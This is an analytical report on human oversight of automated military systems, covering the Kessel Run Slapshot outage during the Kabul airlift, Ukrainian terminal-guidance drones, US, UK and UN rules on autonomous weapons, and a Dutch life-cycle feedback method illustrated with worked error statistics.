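After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States and its partners flew more than 120,000 people out of the city. Planners at an operations centre in Qatar had to give every aircraft precise landing and takeoff times, because Kabul's air traffic controllers were not used to so many flights. The planners used Slapshot, a program that shows planned missions and their assigned aircraft. People made the choices, so Slapshot is not an autonomous system, but the planners needed it to work and could not repair it themselves.

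Slapshot came from Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that grew out of a failed conventional project. Officials had written the requirements for new operations-centre software in 2006. Ten years later the contractors had delivered no code for use in the field, and the estimated development cost had roughly doubled, to $745 million. Kessel Run's programmers instead sat with the planners, who within four months were using a first tool, for refuelling flights. These details and the times below come from *Making the Kessel Run* (2022), an Air & Space Forces Magazine article by Colonel Brian Beachkofski, the unit's commander.

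Kessel Run had designed Slapshot for an ordinary number of missions. It knew that a major operation would overload the program, but had postponed a more than fivefold increase in capacity until the following summer. The evacuation multiplied the number of missions by ten within days, and on 24 August the planners' screens stopped loading.

| Boston time | Response |
|---|---|
| 2:49 am | A Kessel Run liaison officer in Qatar reports the fault. |
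| 4:03 am | A response team starts work. |
| 7:09 am | The developers join and confirm the cause. |
| 8:28 am | The applications crash completely. Twelve minutes later, engineers have cleared the files that had filled the disk. |
| 9:07 am | Engineers have doubled Slapshot's computing capacity. |
| 10:25 am | Developers add a feature that divides the missions on screen into smaller groups. |
| 4:06 pm | The planners confirm that the program works and say they like the new feature. |

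Beachkofski says the repair took 12 hours and 3 minutes from the start of the response. The planners waited 13 hours and 17 minutes from the first report, and more than four of those hours passed before the developers joined. The repair was still extremely fast. Josh Pritchett, a liaison officer, says in *Kessel Run’s SlapShot saves lives*, the unit's press release, that a conventional programme needs six to eight months for an update. Coleman, who wrote the release, reports that loading times fell from between three and six minutes to about three seconds.

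Pritchett and his colleagues took the complaint to Boston and translated each side's jargon for the other. The engineers tried out their changes on a separate copy of the system first, while the liaison officers asked users what they needed most.

Both accounts come from Kessel Run, and they give different dates for the outage. Coleman puts it on 23 August, when the airlift carried more than 21,000 people, its highest daily total. If that date is right, the airlift set its record while Slapshot, its planning tool, was failing, and may have depended on the tool less than the unit's commander suggests. His article doesn't mention any flight that the outage delayed.

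The episode also supports a narrower claim than Ding's, that early contact with users helps developers repair failures quickly but doesn't always prevent them. Kessel Run had stayed close to its users for years, but like the Patriot specialists before Dhahran, it knew of a limit and misjudged when someone would reach it. That contact let its developers repair the failure the same day. Ding adds that this was one mission, and that a mistake might at worst have left an aircraft without a tanker and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He doubts that constant updating suits nuclear command and control.

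The fault was also obvious, which helped because a liaison officer can pass on only the problems that users notice. The new watch on USS Gettysburg, by contrast, did not report a problem with the ship's IFF because they thought it was working.

### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Ukrainian companies develop weapons for units fighting in the same country. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small attack drone that dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flew it by hand, selected a target on his video screen and saw a red flash, which meant the software had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the target. The drone carried no explosive, and the target was an old car that a company employee was driving along a dirt road. In combat, the software takes over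 for about the last 500 metres.

People still make the decision to attack. In CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*, a unit commander orders the strike before a drone with automated targeting takes off. The drone's target lock then keeps it on course if the radio link fails. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), Ukraine developed this kind of lock because jamming was cutting drones off from their operators before they reached their targets. A steep dive can also interrupt a drone's satellite connection, says former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko in an interview relayed by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg (*Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*).

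Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot call the drone back. Choosing the target is then the last human decision, and the pilot has to predict everything that follows. If the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, long enough for a civilian to come round a corner. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such software compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand the situation as an operator would. Another expert told UNN that an error on a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians. Limiting the software to the last few hundred metres removes much, but not all, of that danger.

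The pilot's choice may also depend more on the software than it appears to. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that target recognition now works at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and can pick out camouflaged equipment that deceives the human eye. This is an advantage, but a pilot who cannot make out the object on the screen has little reason to reject the software's label, and is in much the same position as the Patriot crews.

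### How often the drones hit

The best-known success rates come from the same report, whose writer, Kateryna Bondar, is a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. She says that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent (Breaking Defense, 2025). Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the software flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres.

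Bondar's research drew on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. The manufacturers have a commercial interest in the drones, and estimates from interviews are weaker evidence than a comparison of matched attacks with and without the software. The best pilots may also have received the new drones first. The size of the gain is also imprecise. The report describes it as three- to fourfold, which fits a rise from 20 per cent to 70 or 80, but a rise from 10 per cent to 70 would be sevenfold.

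The figures pass a rough check. Suppose that 15 of 100 drones hit when pilots fly them all the way, and 75 of 100 hit with the software. Since the software acts only in the last stretch, at least 75 drones must have reached it. If as many hand-flown drones got there, at least 60 of their 85 failures happened in that stretch. That is believable, because Zhluktenko says operators often lose the signal before impact. The software would therefore help much less where drones fail earlier in the flight.

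The Institute for the Study of War found in mid-2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. The figures therefore describe early users, and results may have been better or worse as use widened in 2026. The figures also omit how often a locked drone hits something the pilot did not choose, which matters most for an operator's trust.

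### From the pilot back to the workshop

Some pilots report faults by telephone. The Pulitzer Center describes a technician in one Ukrainian brigade, known as Moderator, whose pilots ring him at five or seven in the morning to ask why a drone won't fly. His drones trail a fibre-optic cable and do not track targets automatically, but his work shows that a technician sometimes needs to correct the pilots' understanding rather than the drone. His pilots did not see why he gave them a special pencil for cleaning the cable connectors until he showed them a dirty connector under a microscope.

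Developers also get information from people and recordings. Zhluktenko now analyses lessons learned for the 413th Regiment. The Fourth Law, which makes the Lupynis, has a team that tests drones every day, and the company trains the recognition software on hours of combat footage. CSIS adds that such software needs continuous updates with real data because the enemy keeps changing how it hides. Footage lets developers see failures without a tired pilot having to write them up. But it doesn't show what the pilot expected the drone to do, so a developer who relies on footage alone could miss most of the misunderstandings.

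The speed at which corrections reach the front is harder to establish. NPR reports the daily tests but does not say how much time passes between a complaint and a new version, and a company at war has good reason to keep that secret. The speed of the Kabul repair is better documented.

### When the operator's experience goes out of date

Developers cannot stop updating drone software just to spare operators from relearning it. Each innovation in drones soon meets a countermeasure, according to War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College. Even if a pilot kept last year's software, it would behave differently because the enemy had adopted new countermeasures.

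But an update can mislead the people it was meant to help. After the imaginary airfield battery shot down a transport, its makers changed the software so that when one track splits in two, both keep the original identity. A crew with months of experience on the old version would still be watching for false hostile labels on tracks that appear beside others. The new version can make the opposite mistake, because an enemy aircraft that has been flying close to a transport will keep the transport's friendly label when the two separate.

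Frequent updates also give operators less time to learn each version. If a crew has used a version 20 times and it has made no mistakes, the rule of thumb for testing combat aircraft lets them be fairly confident only that it goes wrong less than about 15 per cent of the time. When a new version arrives, the crew has to start counting again, unless they know which parts the developers left alone. A short, plain note of what changed would therefore help operators a good deal.

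Kessel Run released code every 3.3 hours on average in this period, but the releases were spread across several applications and networks, so no single user got new software that often. Still, the feature it added during the outage changed what planners saw in the middle of an operation. When looking for a free landing slot, they now had to remember that a mission missing from the screen might be in another group. The planners in Qatar had a liaison officer in the room to explain this, whereas a drone pilot at the front may have nobody to ask.

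According to a Euromaidan Press headline, the new Ukrainian drones need only 30 minutes of training. If so, retraining after an update should be quick too. Half an hour is probably enough for operators to learn how to lock on, but hardly enough to learn when the lock is likely to be wrong. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed the risk of cutting training because a system is automatic.

When engineers have to work fast, they also favour repairs they can finish quickly. During the Kabul airlift they added computing capacity, cleared a disk and divided up a display. These repairs are all single-loop learning, although neither Kessel Run nor Ding uses the term. Kessel Run had wrongly assumed that work on a known weakness could wait until summer. It holds a blame-free review after every outage, which should reduce the fear that Argyris thought made people hide errors. But Beachkofski does not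 say whether the review changed how the unit decides what can wait.

Retraining a drone's software to recognise new camouflage is also single-loop, because it leaves in place the assumption that a pilot who chooses the target has enough control over what follows. Each increase in the range of recognition weakens that assumption slightly, but no single update may be large enough to make anyone reconsider it. A formal duty to retest a system after even small changes could prompt people to do so.

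### New requirements and new jobs

Defenders of rapid development can reply that close contact with users changes a unit's assumptions and jobs as well as its code. Kessel Run begins a project by interviewing users and watching how they work, and does not assume that a requirements document from 2006 is still accurate. This is double-loop learning, because the unit gave up the assumption that officials can specify beforehand what operators will need. It also created the job of liaison officer, which a waterfall project needs much less.

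The US Army has also begun to bring users and developers together. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes a recent trial, Project Sandhills 2.0, in which soldiers at Fort Bragg flew small drones during an obstacle-breaching exercise. The soldiers and industry representatives collected feedback for future equipment. Ding would presumably approve if the results reach the companies before they settle their designs.

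The clearest change of role is the Army's new robotics technician. Lieutenant General Jonathan Braga, who then led Army special operations, raised the idea in July 2022 when asked about lessons from Ukraine. He questioned whether a Special Forces team of 12 soldiers, a structure set in 1952, could still do everything the Army asked of it, and wondered whether the future unit might be two people and 20 drones (Army Times, *New MOS and formations could come to Army spec ops*, 2022).

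The first ten technicians took up the job in October 2026. According to Military Times' *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (2026), they will program, build and repair autonomous systems, solve problems in the field and advise commanders at brigade and group level. Their 19-week course includes building drones that navigate without GPS or radio. Chief Warrant Officer Jerry Brown said the work "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat" for a member of a Special Forces team. Creating the job is also double-loop learning (again, not the Army's label), because it drops the assumption that existing operators can take on each new machine on top of their other work.

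The technicians are weaker evidence for the value of feedback to developers. The Army created the job mainly to avoid overloading its operators, and the duties it has announced do not include reporting faults to manufacturers, though they could easily expand to do so. Someone who can program a drone can tell its maker exactly what went wrong and tell a crew what the latest update changed. In *The real job of the Army’s new ‘robotics technicians’ is constant adaptation*, Tucker (2026) reports that the Special Forces' training chief believes the Army needs more than pilots and mechanics. Modern War Institute's *Building the Army's Human Advantage* likewise argues that soldiers must keep adapting to software updates, and that an army that treats this as a spare-time duty will struggle.

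More than four years passed between Braga's remarks and the ten technicians, who will look after software that its developers may change many times a year. The Army still gives some of the work to ordinary operators. Myers (2026) reports in *10th Special Forces Group Enhances Drone Proficiency Through Advanced Training* that in February 2026 a group of Green Berets spent three weeks at Fort Carson learning to solder, program, fly and repair small drones, in addition to the other skills their job requires.

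## What US, British and international rules require

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, already requires the US armed forces to retest a weapon when its software changes. It also sets out what operators must be able to understand, see and switch off. The directive is departmental policy rather than law. It covers both weapons that choose their own targets and weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The imaginary airfield battery belongs to the first group in automatic mode and the second in manual mode. Ukraine's drones, whose pilots pick the target before the software takes over, would belong to the second group.

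All of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department doesn't define "appropriate", but is more specific about the controls.

### Three duties for a console

The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, such as a display that clearly indicates what the operator has to do and what the system will do. On the battery, the same red symbol appears in both modes, so the makers would have to add a message such as "launches in 8 seconds unless you cancel" or "waiting for your approval". The display would also have to show how settings combine. The Patriot tactical director who ordered launchers switched to ready in 2003 needed to see that a ready launcher would fire in automatic mode.

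The word "trained" leaves a loophole. Designers can excuse a confusing screen because the course explains it, and instructors can shorten the course because the screen is supposed to be easy to use. To close it, testers would have to use soldiers with only the training that ordinary crews get.

The directive also requires the interface to give transparent feedback on the system's status. The 2012 version asked for "traceable" feedback, as quoted in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for UNIDIR. The change seems useful, because a logbook can make a fault traceable, as it did on USS Gettysburg, without the next watch hearing of it. But the directive does not specify how much history "status" includes. If an IFF set has failed and recovered five times that evening, a green lamp is accurate but would still mislead the operator. The system's status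 also does not obviously include the target's behaviour, so this requirement alone would not have given the crew of the Vincennes an arrow showing that the airliner was climbing.

Finally, operators need clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions. The battery would need one control to cancel a single launch and another to return to manual mode, and its crew would have to know what happens to a countdown already running when they change mode. Changing modes is itself risky. Puscas describes preliminary research in which crashes followed when drivers thought their car was more automated than it was at that moment. A good console would therefore confirm the new mode and show which tasks the operator had just taken back.

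The directive sets no time limit for switching a function off, but its definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon implies one, because operators must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The battery's operator had ten seconds to cancel but needed twenty-two to check with the control tower. On a strict reading, which is not the department's own, the weapon was therefore not operator-supervised.

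Puscas warns that designers may take "readily understandable" to mean simple. Many specialists in how people work with complex machines think a simplified screen only hides the complexity from the user. A plain "hostile" label is easy to read but leaves out the information an operator would need to question it.

### Training, and testing after a change

The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do. They must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including enemy action against it. The Patriot crews of 2003 would probably have met a standard based on drills but not this one. Trainers can teach a system's limits only if someone discloses them, and one expert told Puscas that engineers tend to stress where a system works best and find it hard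 to be open about its weaknesses.

The rules on retesting rely on two technical terms. An "operating state" is a description of the system's status at one moment, and a "state transition matrix" shows which states can lead to which others. Suppose the battery has two modes, its launchers can be on standby or ready, and its IFF can be working or broken. That gives

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states, and 8 × 7 = 56 possible changes from one state to another.

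One of those 56 possible changes is from standby to ready in automatic mode, which led Patriot to fire at a false track. If an update adds a third mode, there are 12 states and 12 × 11 = 132 possible changes. Someone has to check each one, even though most will be harmless or impossible.

After a system's first operational tests, the services must test any further changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests of each new or revised operating state, and a change to the matrix of transitions between states may require tests of the whole system. The amount of testing a small update gets therefore depends largely on the director. The director's staff would have to work quickly, because the department wants proof that developers can reprogram its AI weapons fast.

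None of these rules requires anyone to retrain the crew after a software update. Training has to be reviewed only periodically, so a crew could spend months using software that the testers understand better than they do.

The services must also watch for changes in the design or the operating environment that call for more tests. The Army's decision to put Patriot launchers on standby changed only how soldiers used the equipment, not its design or operating environment. The directive mentions changes in "use" only in a list of things that senior officials check before a new weapon enters service.

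### The weapons that skip the senior review

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against fast or massed attacks do not need this approval if they fire only at objects such as missiles and aircraft. Patriot and Aegis have roughly this role. The requirements for consoles, training and testing still apply to such weapons, but the three officials do not have to verify that crews have demonstrated they can exercise judgment with them.

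The practical argument for the exemption is that these weapons have to react quickly and armed forces have used them for decades. But the Army had fielded Patriot 19 years before the 2003 shootdowns, so long service is poor evidence that crews understand a system. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the three duties for the console.

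Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and said it had not radically changed the 2012 policy. That seems right for the part of the policy that covers operators. The revision was what this report calls single-loop learning, because the department improved the wording but still assumed that a trained person with a clear display can exercise judgment in the time available.

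A larger revision may be coming. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. No revision appears to have been published by the 3 September deadline. CSIS wants the rules to treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon. That would matter for tools like those in the Air Force's planning trials, because the current directive covers only weapons. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

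The Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026. The revision is unpublished, but Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the passage is about the future and the official was describing the present.

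This revision changes a governing assumption, but calling it double-loop learning is harder to justify, because the Joint Staff attributes it to exercises, wargames and forecasts, and no published account describes an error that it corrects. The revision also gives people the monitoring job that Hawley thought they could not do reliably.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The bill would also forbid planning attacks with AI unless people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the senators do not explain what that phrase means either.

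### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive covers AI throughout defence, including planning software as well as weapons, and is meant to put into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The principle of understanding requires that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that designers deliberately build in ways for them to do so. The principle of responsibility requires the ministry to define how people exercise control throughout the system's life. The principle of reliability bears on prediction because a project must demonstrate that its system is reliable and robust.

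The British principles are broader and less concrete than the American duties. A designer could use the American text as a rough checklist for a console. The British principle might require more of the designer, because an operator who understands an output knows why the battery labelled a track hostile, as well as what will happen next. But here too, much depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

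The UN group of government experts works under a treaty on conventional weapons and is due to report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its drafts bind nobody unless governments agree to adopt them. In 2019 the group's list of possible ways to reduce risk included training for personnel and "readily understandable human-machine interfaces and controls", which is close to the American wording. According to a passage in the report of its 2021 session, commanders and operators should be able to assess a weapon's effects properly before they use it. A 2025 draft, quoted by Wood (2026), would require the effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using the weapon.

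The UN texts therefore put more weight on predicting effects than on predicting the machine's next action. A commander might meet the 2025 standard without knowing which way a drone will turn, as long as he knows whom it could harm. The group has been more cautious than the Americans about requiring that weapons can be switched off. Its chair's summary of the 2020 discussions noted that such a duty might go beyond what states require of their existing weapons.

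The central phrase in the talks has also changed. Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined "meaningful human control" in 2013 while urging the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted such control over each individual attack. The UN group now writes of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this is probably because some governments found the older phrase too political. The new phrase, like the old one, leaves open whether somebody has to be watching when the weapon fires.

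### Three ways to control a weapon

Puscas uses three categories of control that the research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2020. People can control a weapon through its parameters, the environment in which they use it, and their interaction with it during use. An interface helps with all three, though not equally.

Parameters include the type of target. The army could set the battery to engage only tracks faster than 500 metres per second, which would spare a transport flying at 250. The interface can show this setting and repeat an order back before the system acts on it. In an example from one of Puscas's interviews, an operator enters a target's coordinates, and the system responds with its own coordinates and an estimate of the damage to the surroundings. Such a check could catch a typing error but not a badly chosen speed limit, such as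 one that excludes the enemy's slower missiles.

Limits on the environment restrict where and when a weapon may be used. The army could forbid the battery to fire into an air corridor whenever transport aircraft are due. The screen can show the corridor, count down to the end of the closure and warn the crew if an aircraft strays outside. But it can only show what the sensors detect and what people have entered. If a transport is late and nobody updates the schedule, the screen will show that the closure has ended before the aircraft has passed. Operators far from the weapon are especially likely to miss this error because they can't look outside to check.

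Interaction during use means watching the weapon and stopping it if necessary. The interface matters most at this stage because an operator cannot intervene without one. However, even a good interface does not ensure that the operator has enough time or is paying attention. An expert who described long quiet spells in command centres told Puscas that it is hard to make sense of a sudden event "no matter how good the interface is".

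Designers have tried to keep operators alert with prompts to check the system's status. A British defence study from 2018 suggested having operators search for particular objects or investigate anomalies. Mica Endsley, whose theory underlies the transparency experiments, told Puscas that operators need meaningful tasks. Meaningful tasks seem the better remedy, because operators will soon dismiss prompts without checking if the status is nearly always normal.

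Puscas is also sceptical about showing a probability, such as an 87 per cent chance that a target is legitimate. Operators do not know whether 87 per cent is enough, or what the other 13 per cent consists of. A commander could set the threshold beforehand by weighing the harm of a mistake against the harm of holding fire. To explain the remaining doubt, the screen has to show a reason, such as "IFF equipment has failed".

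Her study is based on published research, much of it about cars and other automated machines, and on eight expert interviews. It is good evidence of what tends to go wrong when people supervise machines, but weaker evidence of how often that would happen with a particular weapon.

### When a veto is only nominal

Critics of live supervision want different things. Hawley's complaint is practical. He concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. For legal and moral reasons, Human Rights Watch wants people to control individual attacks and wants a ban on weapons that attack without such control. Both think a person who presses a key without understanding the target adds very little.

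A nominal veto can do harm, because it lets an institution blame the operator. Puscas raises this concern about a perfectly transparent system, where the operator might be held entirely responsible for any error. The Patriot tactical director faced a recommended reprimand for not aborting a missile he had not meant to fire.

Nathan Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, agrees that having a button to press is not the same as having control, but concludes that people can meaningfully control a weapon they can no longer watch or recall. He argues that a legal requirement for direct control over every attack would rule out many missile defences that armies have used for decades with little objection.

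Wood's argument depends on separating control of a weapon from control of the outcome. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building cannot know where each fragment will go, but he still controls the grenade if he knows what grenades do and has good reason to throw it. Wood borrows a distinction between the "firing loop", in which a system carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. He thinks control belongs in the policy loop.

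He illustrates this with a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The operator who launches it has to know this and choose a place and time without bulldozers, perhaps open country at night, when farmers have gone home. The operator can also limit its range, set it to shut down after an hour, or require a match from several sensors before it attacks.

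Requiring agreement between sensors helps only if they make different mistakes. A bulldozer is both loud and heavy, so the microphone and the ground sensor may both misidentify it. A camera would add more protection than a second microphone, at least in clear weather.

Time is a bigger difficulty for the comparison with a grenade. Suppose that civilian vehicles cross the area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that at least one appears within t hours is

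1 − e^(−t/10).

At an invented rate of traffic, the chance that a vehicle arrives is about 0.01 per cent in the five seconds before a grenade explodes, about 10 per cent while a weapon searches for an hour, and about 45 per cent if it searches for six. The vehicle is in danger only if the weapon mistakes it for a tank. Still, the person who launches the weapon has to know how busy the road will be later, while the soldier with the grenade mostly has to know what is there now. Wood accepts that greater distance and delay require greater precautions.

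The two views ask for different knowledge at different times.

| | What the person must know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Live supervision | Whether this target is what the label says, which equipment is working, and how to stop the attack | In the seconds or minutes before the weapon strikes |
| Limits set before launch | What the weapon confuses with its targets, who might enter the area, and how long and how far it can go | Before launch, with time to ask others |

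Setting limits in advance gives planners time to look things up, which a tired operator with ten seconds to act doesn't have. But Wood's case is philosophical, and he offers no trial showing that planners set limits well. The Tornado shootdown gives some reason to doubt that they do, because the people who planned the route home had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. Wood also assumes that the people who deploy the weapons act in good faith and know them well, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He says he is not arguing for using autonomous weapons, only that a lack of control need not be the objection to them.

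He thinks even people who approve every strike can have less control with software that recommends targets than with a weapon that works alone within limits they chose, because they see the software's answer first and may stop thinking for themselves. His view is consistent with the experiment in which participants studied the evidence before seeing the computer's advice.

Somebody still has to pay attention after limits are set, because the limits rest on assumptions such as "the transports have landed" or "the IFF works". Puscas points out that events can invalidate a plan's assumptions after it begins. Checking those assumptions is easier than checking every target, because a schedule or a faulty IFF set usually gives more than ten seconds' warning. On the Gettysburg, a rule restricting fire whenever IFF was unreliable would have required the crew to report each failure, but not quick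 reactions from the watch.

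## A Dutch method for learning across a system's life

Limits that a commander sets before launch can go out of date, for example when a road gets busier or an update changes what the software mistakes for a tank. Somebody then has to notice, tell the people who set the limits and get them changed. In the 2024 chapter *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, propose a method for doing this throughout a system's life.

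Like UNIDIR's researchers, they think human control begins long before an attack. They take two conditions for meaningful human control from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven. The system should respond to the moral reasons of the people who deploy it, and every outcome should be traceable to at least one person who helped design or operate the system.

### Four loops

The method consists of four feedback loops, one inside another. Each takes longer to complete than the one inside it.

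| Loop | What people do | What they could report outwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operation (innermost) | Set the system up for a mission, use it or decide not to, and review what happened | Errors, near misses, reasons for leaving it switched off |
| Development | Build and test the software, train the crew, organise the unit around it | Requirements that they cannot meet |
| Design | Decide what the people and the software will each do | Uses that the rules did not foresee |
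| Governance (outermost) | Make laws, policies and ethical principles | |

Requirements pass inwards from governance to the operators, whose experience passes back outwards. On the imaginary airfield battery, a governance rule might require that an operator be able to stop a launch. Designers turn the rule into a cancel key and a countdown, developers build them, and the crew then discovers that the countdown is too short for a call to the control tower. If that finding stays in the crew's logbook, the designers will go on believing that they have satisfied the rule.

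Heijnen and colleagues find weaknesses in how these loops currently work. Governance relies on committees and debates that often happen only once and that consider particular systems only when an event draws attention to them. Few people study the period between development and use, when a unit adapts a system to a particular place and mission, and there are no good methods for it. A vague requirement can also leave a moral decision to a programmer. If the designers ask for "safety" without defining it, the programmer has to decide how close a bystander may stand. Developers therefore need an agreed way to send such questions back.

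Heijnen and colleagues do not use the terms single-loop and double-loop learning, and learning in their outer loops is not automatically double-loop. For example, a ministry that responds to an accident only by adding a reporting form acts in the governance loop without changing any assumption. A crew in the innermost loop can discover that an assumption is false, but someone in a loop further out usually has to replace it because it is built into the equipment or the rules.

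### Guns at a base gate

Heijnen and colleagues illustrate the method with a base in a city. For months, attackers have driven cars full of explosives at its gate. The cars look like ordinary traffic until they accelerate, which leaves the guards very little time to react. The base commander has authorised RivalReveal, a fictional set of rapid-fire guns that can stop a light vehicle. A guard activates the guns remotely, and they then fire automatically within a target zone the unit defined beforehand. Space is so tight that the unit cannot always keep its own people out of the zone. The main danger is that the guns hit bystanders. The guard may also mistake an innocent car for an attacker, or the reverse.

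Before anyone uses the guns, reviewers check whether they comply with existing rules. Their findings shape the controls and what the guns do automatically if something fails. Trainers then prepare the guards, and testers evaluate the whole arrangement. Once the guns are in service, the unit keeps recording incidents and everyday experience, which may lead to better training, a different design or new ethical guidelines.

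The scenario is deliberately simple and ends before anything goes wrong. It includes no error rates and does not specify how much unfavorable evidence should lead to which change, so the numbers below are invented.

### Nine errors where four were expected

Suppose the software labels each approaching vehicle and the guard decides whether to fire. Based on tests, the unit expected the guard and the software together to misidentify 2 per cent of vehicles. It has since logged 200 cases, some from simulations and some from recordings of real traffic that reviewers checked. It expected four errors but found nine.

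A Poisson model gives the probability of each possible number of errors when they occur independently at a known average rate. With an average of four, the chance of nine or more is

1 − e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2! + … + 4⁸/8!) ≈ 0.021, or about 2 per cent.

Nine errors could be bad luck, but a system still as good as the tests suggested would have only a 2 per cent chance of making that many or more. This 2 per cent is not the probability that the system is fine. The best estimate of the error rate is now 4.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 8.5 per cent.

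A unit that treats nine errors in a batch of 200 cases as its alarm has about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over twelve separate batches, so an alarm should lead to an investigation and not automatically to scrapping the guns. Missed alarms are a more serious problem. If the true error rate doubled to 4 per cent, a batch would still contain fewer than nine errors about 59 per cent of the time. The unit would do better to keep a running total as well as judging each batch on its own.

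The total can also hide where the errors come from. Suppose 150 of the cases were simulated and produced three errors, the expected 2 per cent, while the 50 real ones produced six. At the expected rate, the chance of six or more errors in 50 cases is about 6 in 10,000. In *Bounded Autonomy*, the closing chapter of the same book, Schraagen warns that testers often evaluate systems under conditions unlike those of actual use. These results would be strong evidence of such a mismatch, unless reviewers had chosen the strangest recordings to check. Reviewers should choose recordings at random and keep a separate file for the strange ones.

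### A new threshold or a new job

The unit's easiest response is to change a threshold. Suppose the software gives each vehicle a score out of 100 and labels it hostile if the score is above 80. Of the 200 cases, 180 were innocent vehicles and 20 were simulated attacks. The guard and the software misidentified seven innocent vehicles and missed two attacks. The unit raises the threshold to 90 and replays the cases.

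| | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent vehicles misidentified, of 180 | 7 | 3 |
| Attacks missed, of 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Total errors | 9 | 8 |

The total has fallen, but the guns now miss one attack in four, compared with one in ten before. The unit should decide knowingly whether to accept that in order to spare innocent drivers. Changing the threshold is single-loop learning because it leaves in place the assumption that a guard can check the software's label before the car reaches the gate.

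The logs may show that this assumption is false. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers the last 100 metres in five seconds. If the guard needs two seconds to notice the label and four to examine the camera picture, no threshold will give him enough time to check. The unit could instead stop every car at a checkpoint further up the road, and use the guns only against a vehicle that drives through it. The guard would then watch for people in the target zone and keep the guns switched off while anyone is there, and would no longer have to judge what a driver intends.

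That would be double-loop learning, because the unit would no longer rely on a five-second judgement. But the soldiers at the checkpoint would be more exposed to the bombs, and a frightened driver fleeing gunfire might go straight through. The methods Heijnen and colleagues describe include changing the surroundings, such as fencing off the area where an AI system works. Such changes may help more than another adjustment to the software.

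The unit cannot work out which correction it needs from the number of errors alone. If most of the misidentified cars were white vans at dusk, the developers probably need more pictures of them in that light. If the guards fired before opening the camera picture, the problem is more likely to be a lack of time. Schraagen compares blaming the operator to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the way the work was organised. He treats human error as a sign that the system needs redesigning. That is a good starting point for an inquiry, though a guard can also be careless.

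After either correction, the unit has to start counting again. If it then logs 300 independent cases without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent, by the same rule of three as for combat aircraft. A system with that error rate would get through 300 cases without a mistake about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If 500 cars approach the gate each day, a 1 per cent error rate would affect an average of five drivers a day.

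### What to record, and who can stop the guns

Reviewers can tell whether the display was slow or the guard was careless only if they can reconstruct what the guard knew. The log should therefore contain at least five things for every case, including those in which nobody fired.

| Record | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera picture, speed, which sensors were working | The software never had a clear view |
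| Mode | Guns on standby, or ready to fire automatically | The guard thought the guns would wait |
| Display | The exact screen, with times | The warning appeared too late, or behind another window |
| Operator action | Opened the picture after four seconds, fired after six | The guard had no time to check, or did not try |
| Outcome | Search found no explosives | The label was wrong |

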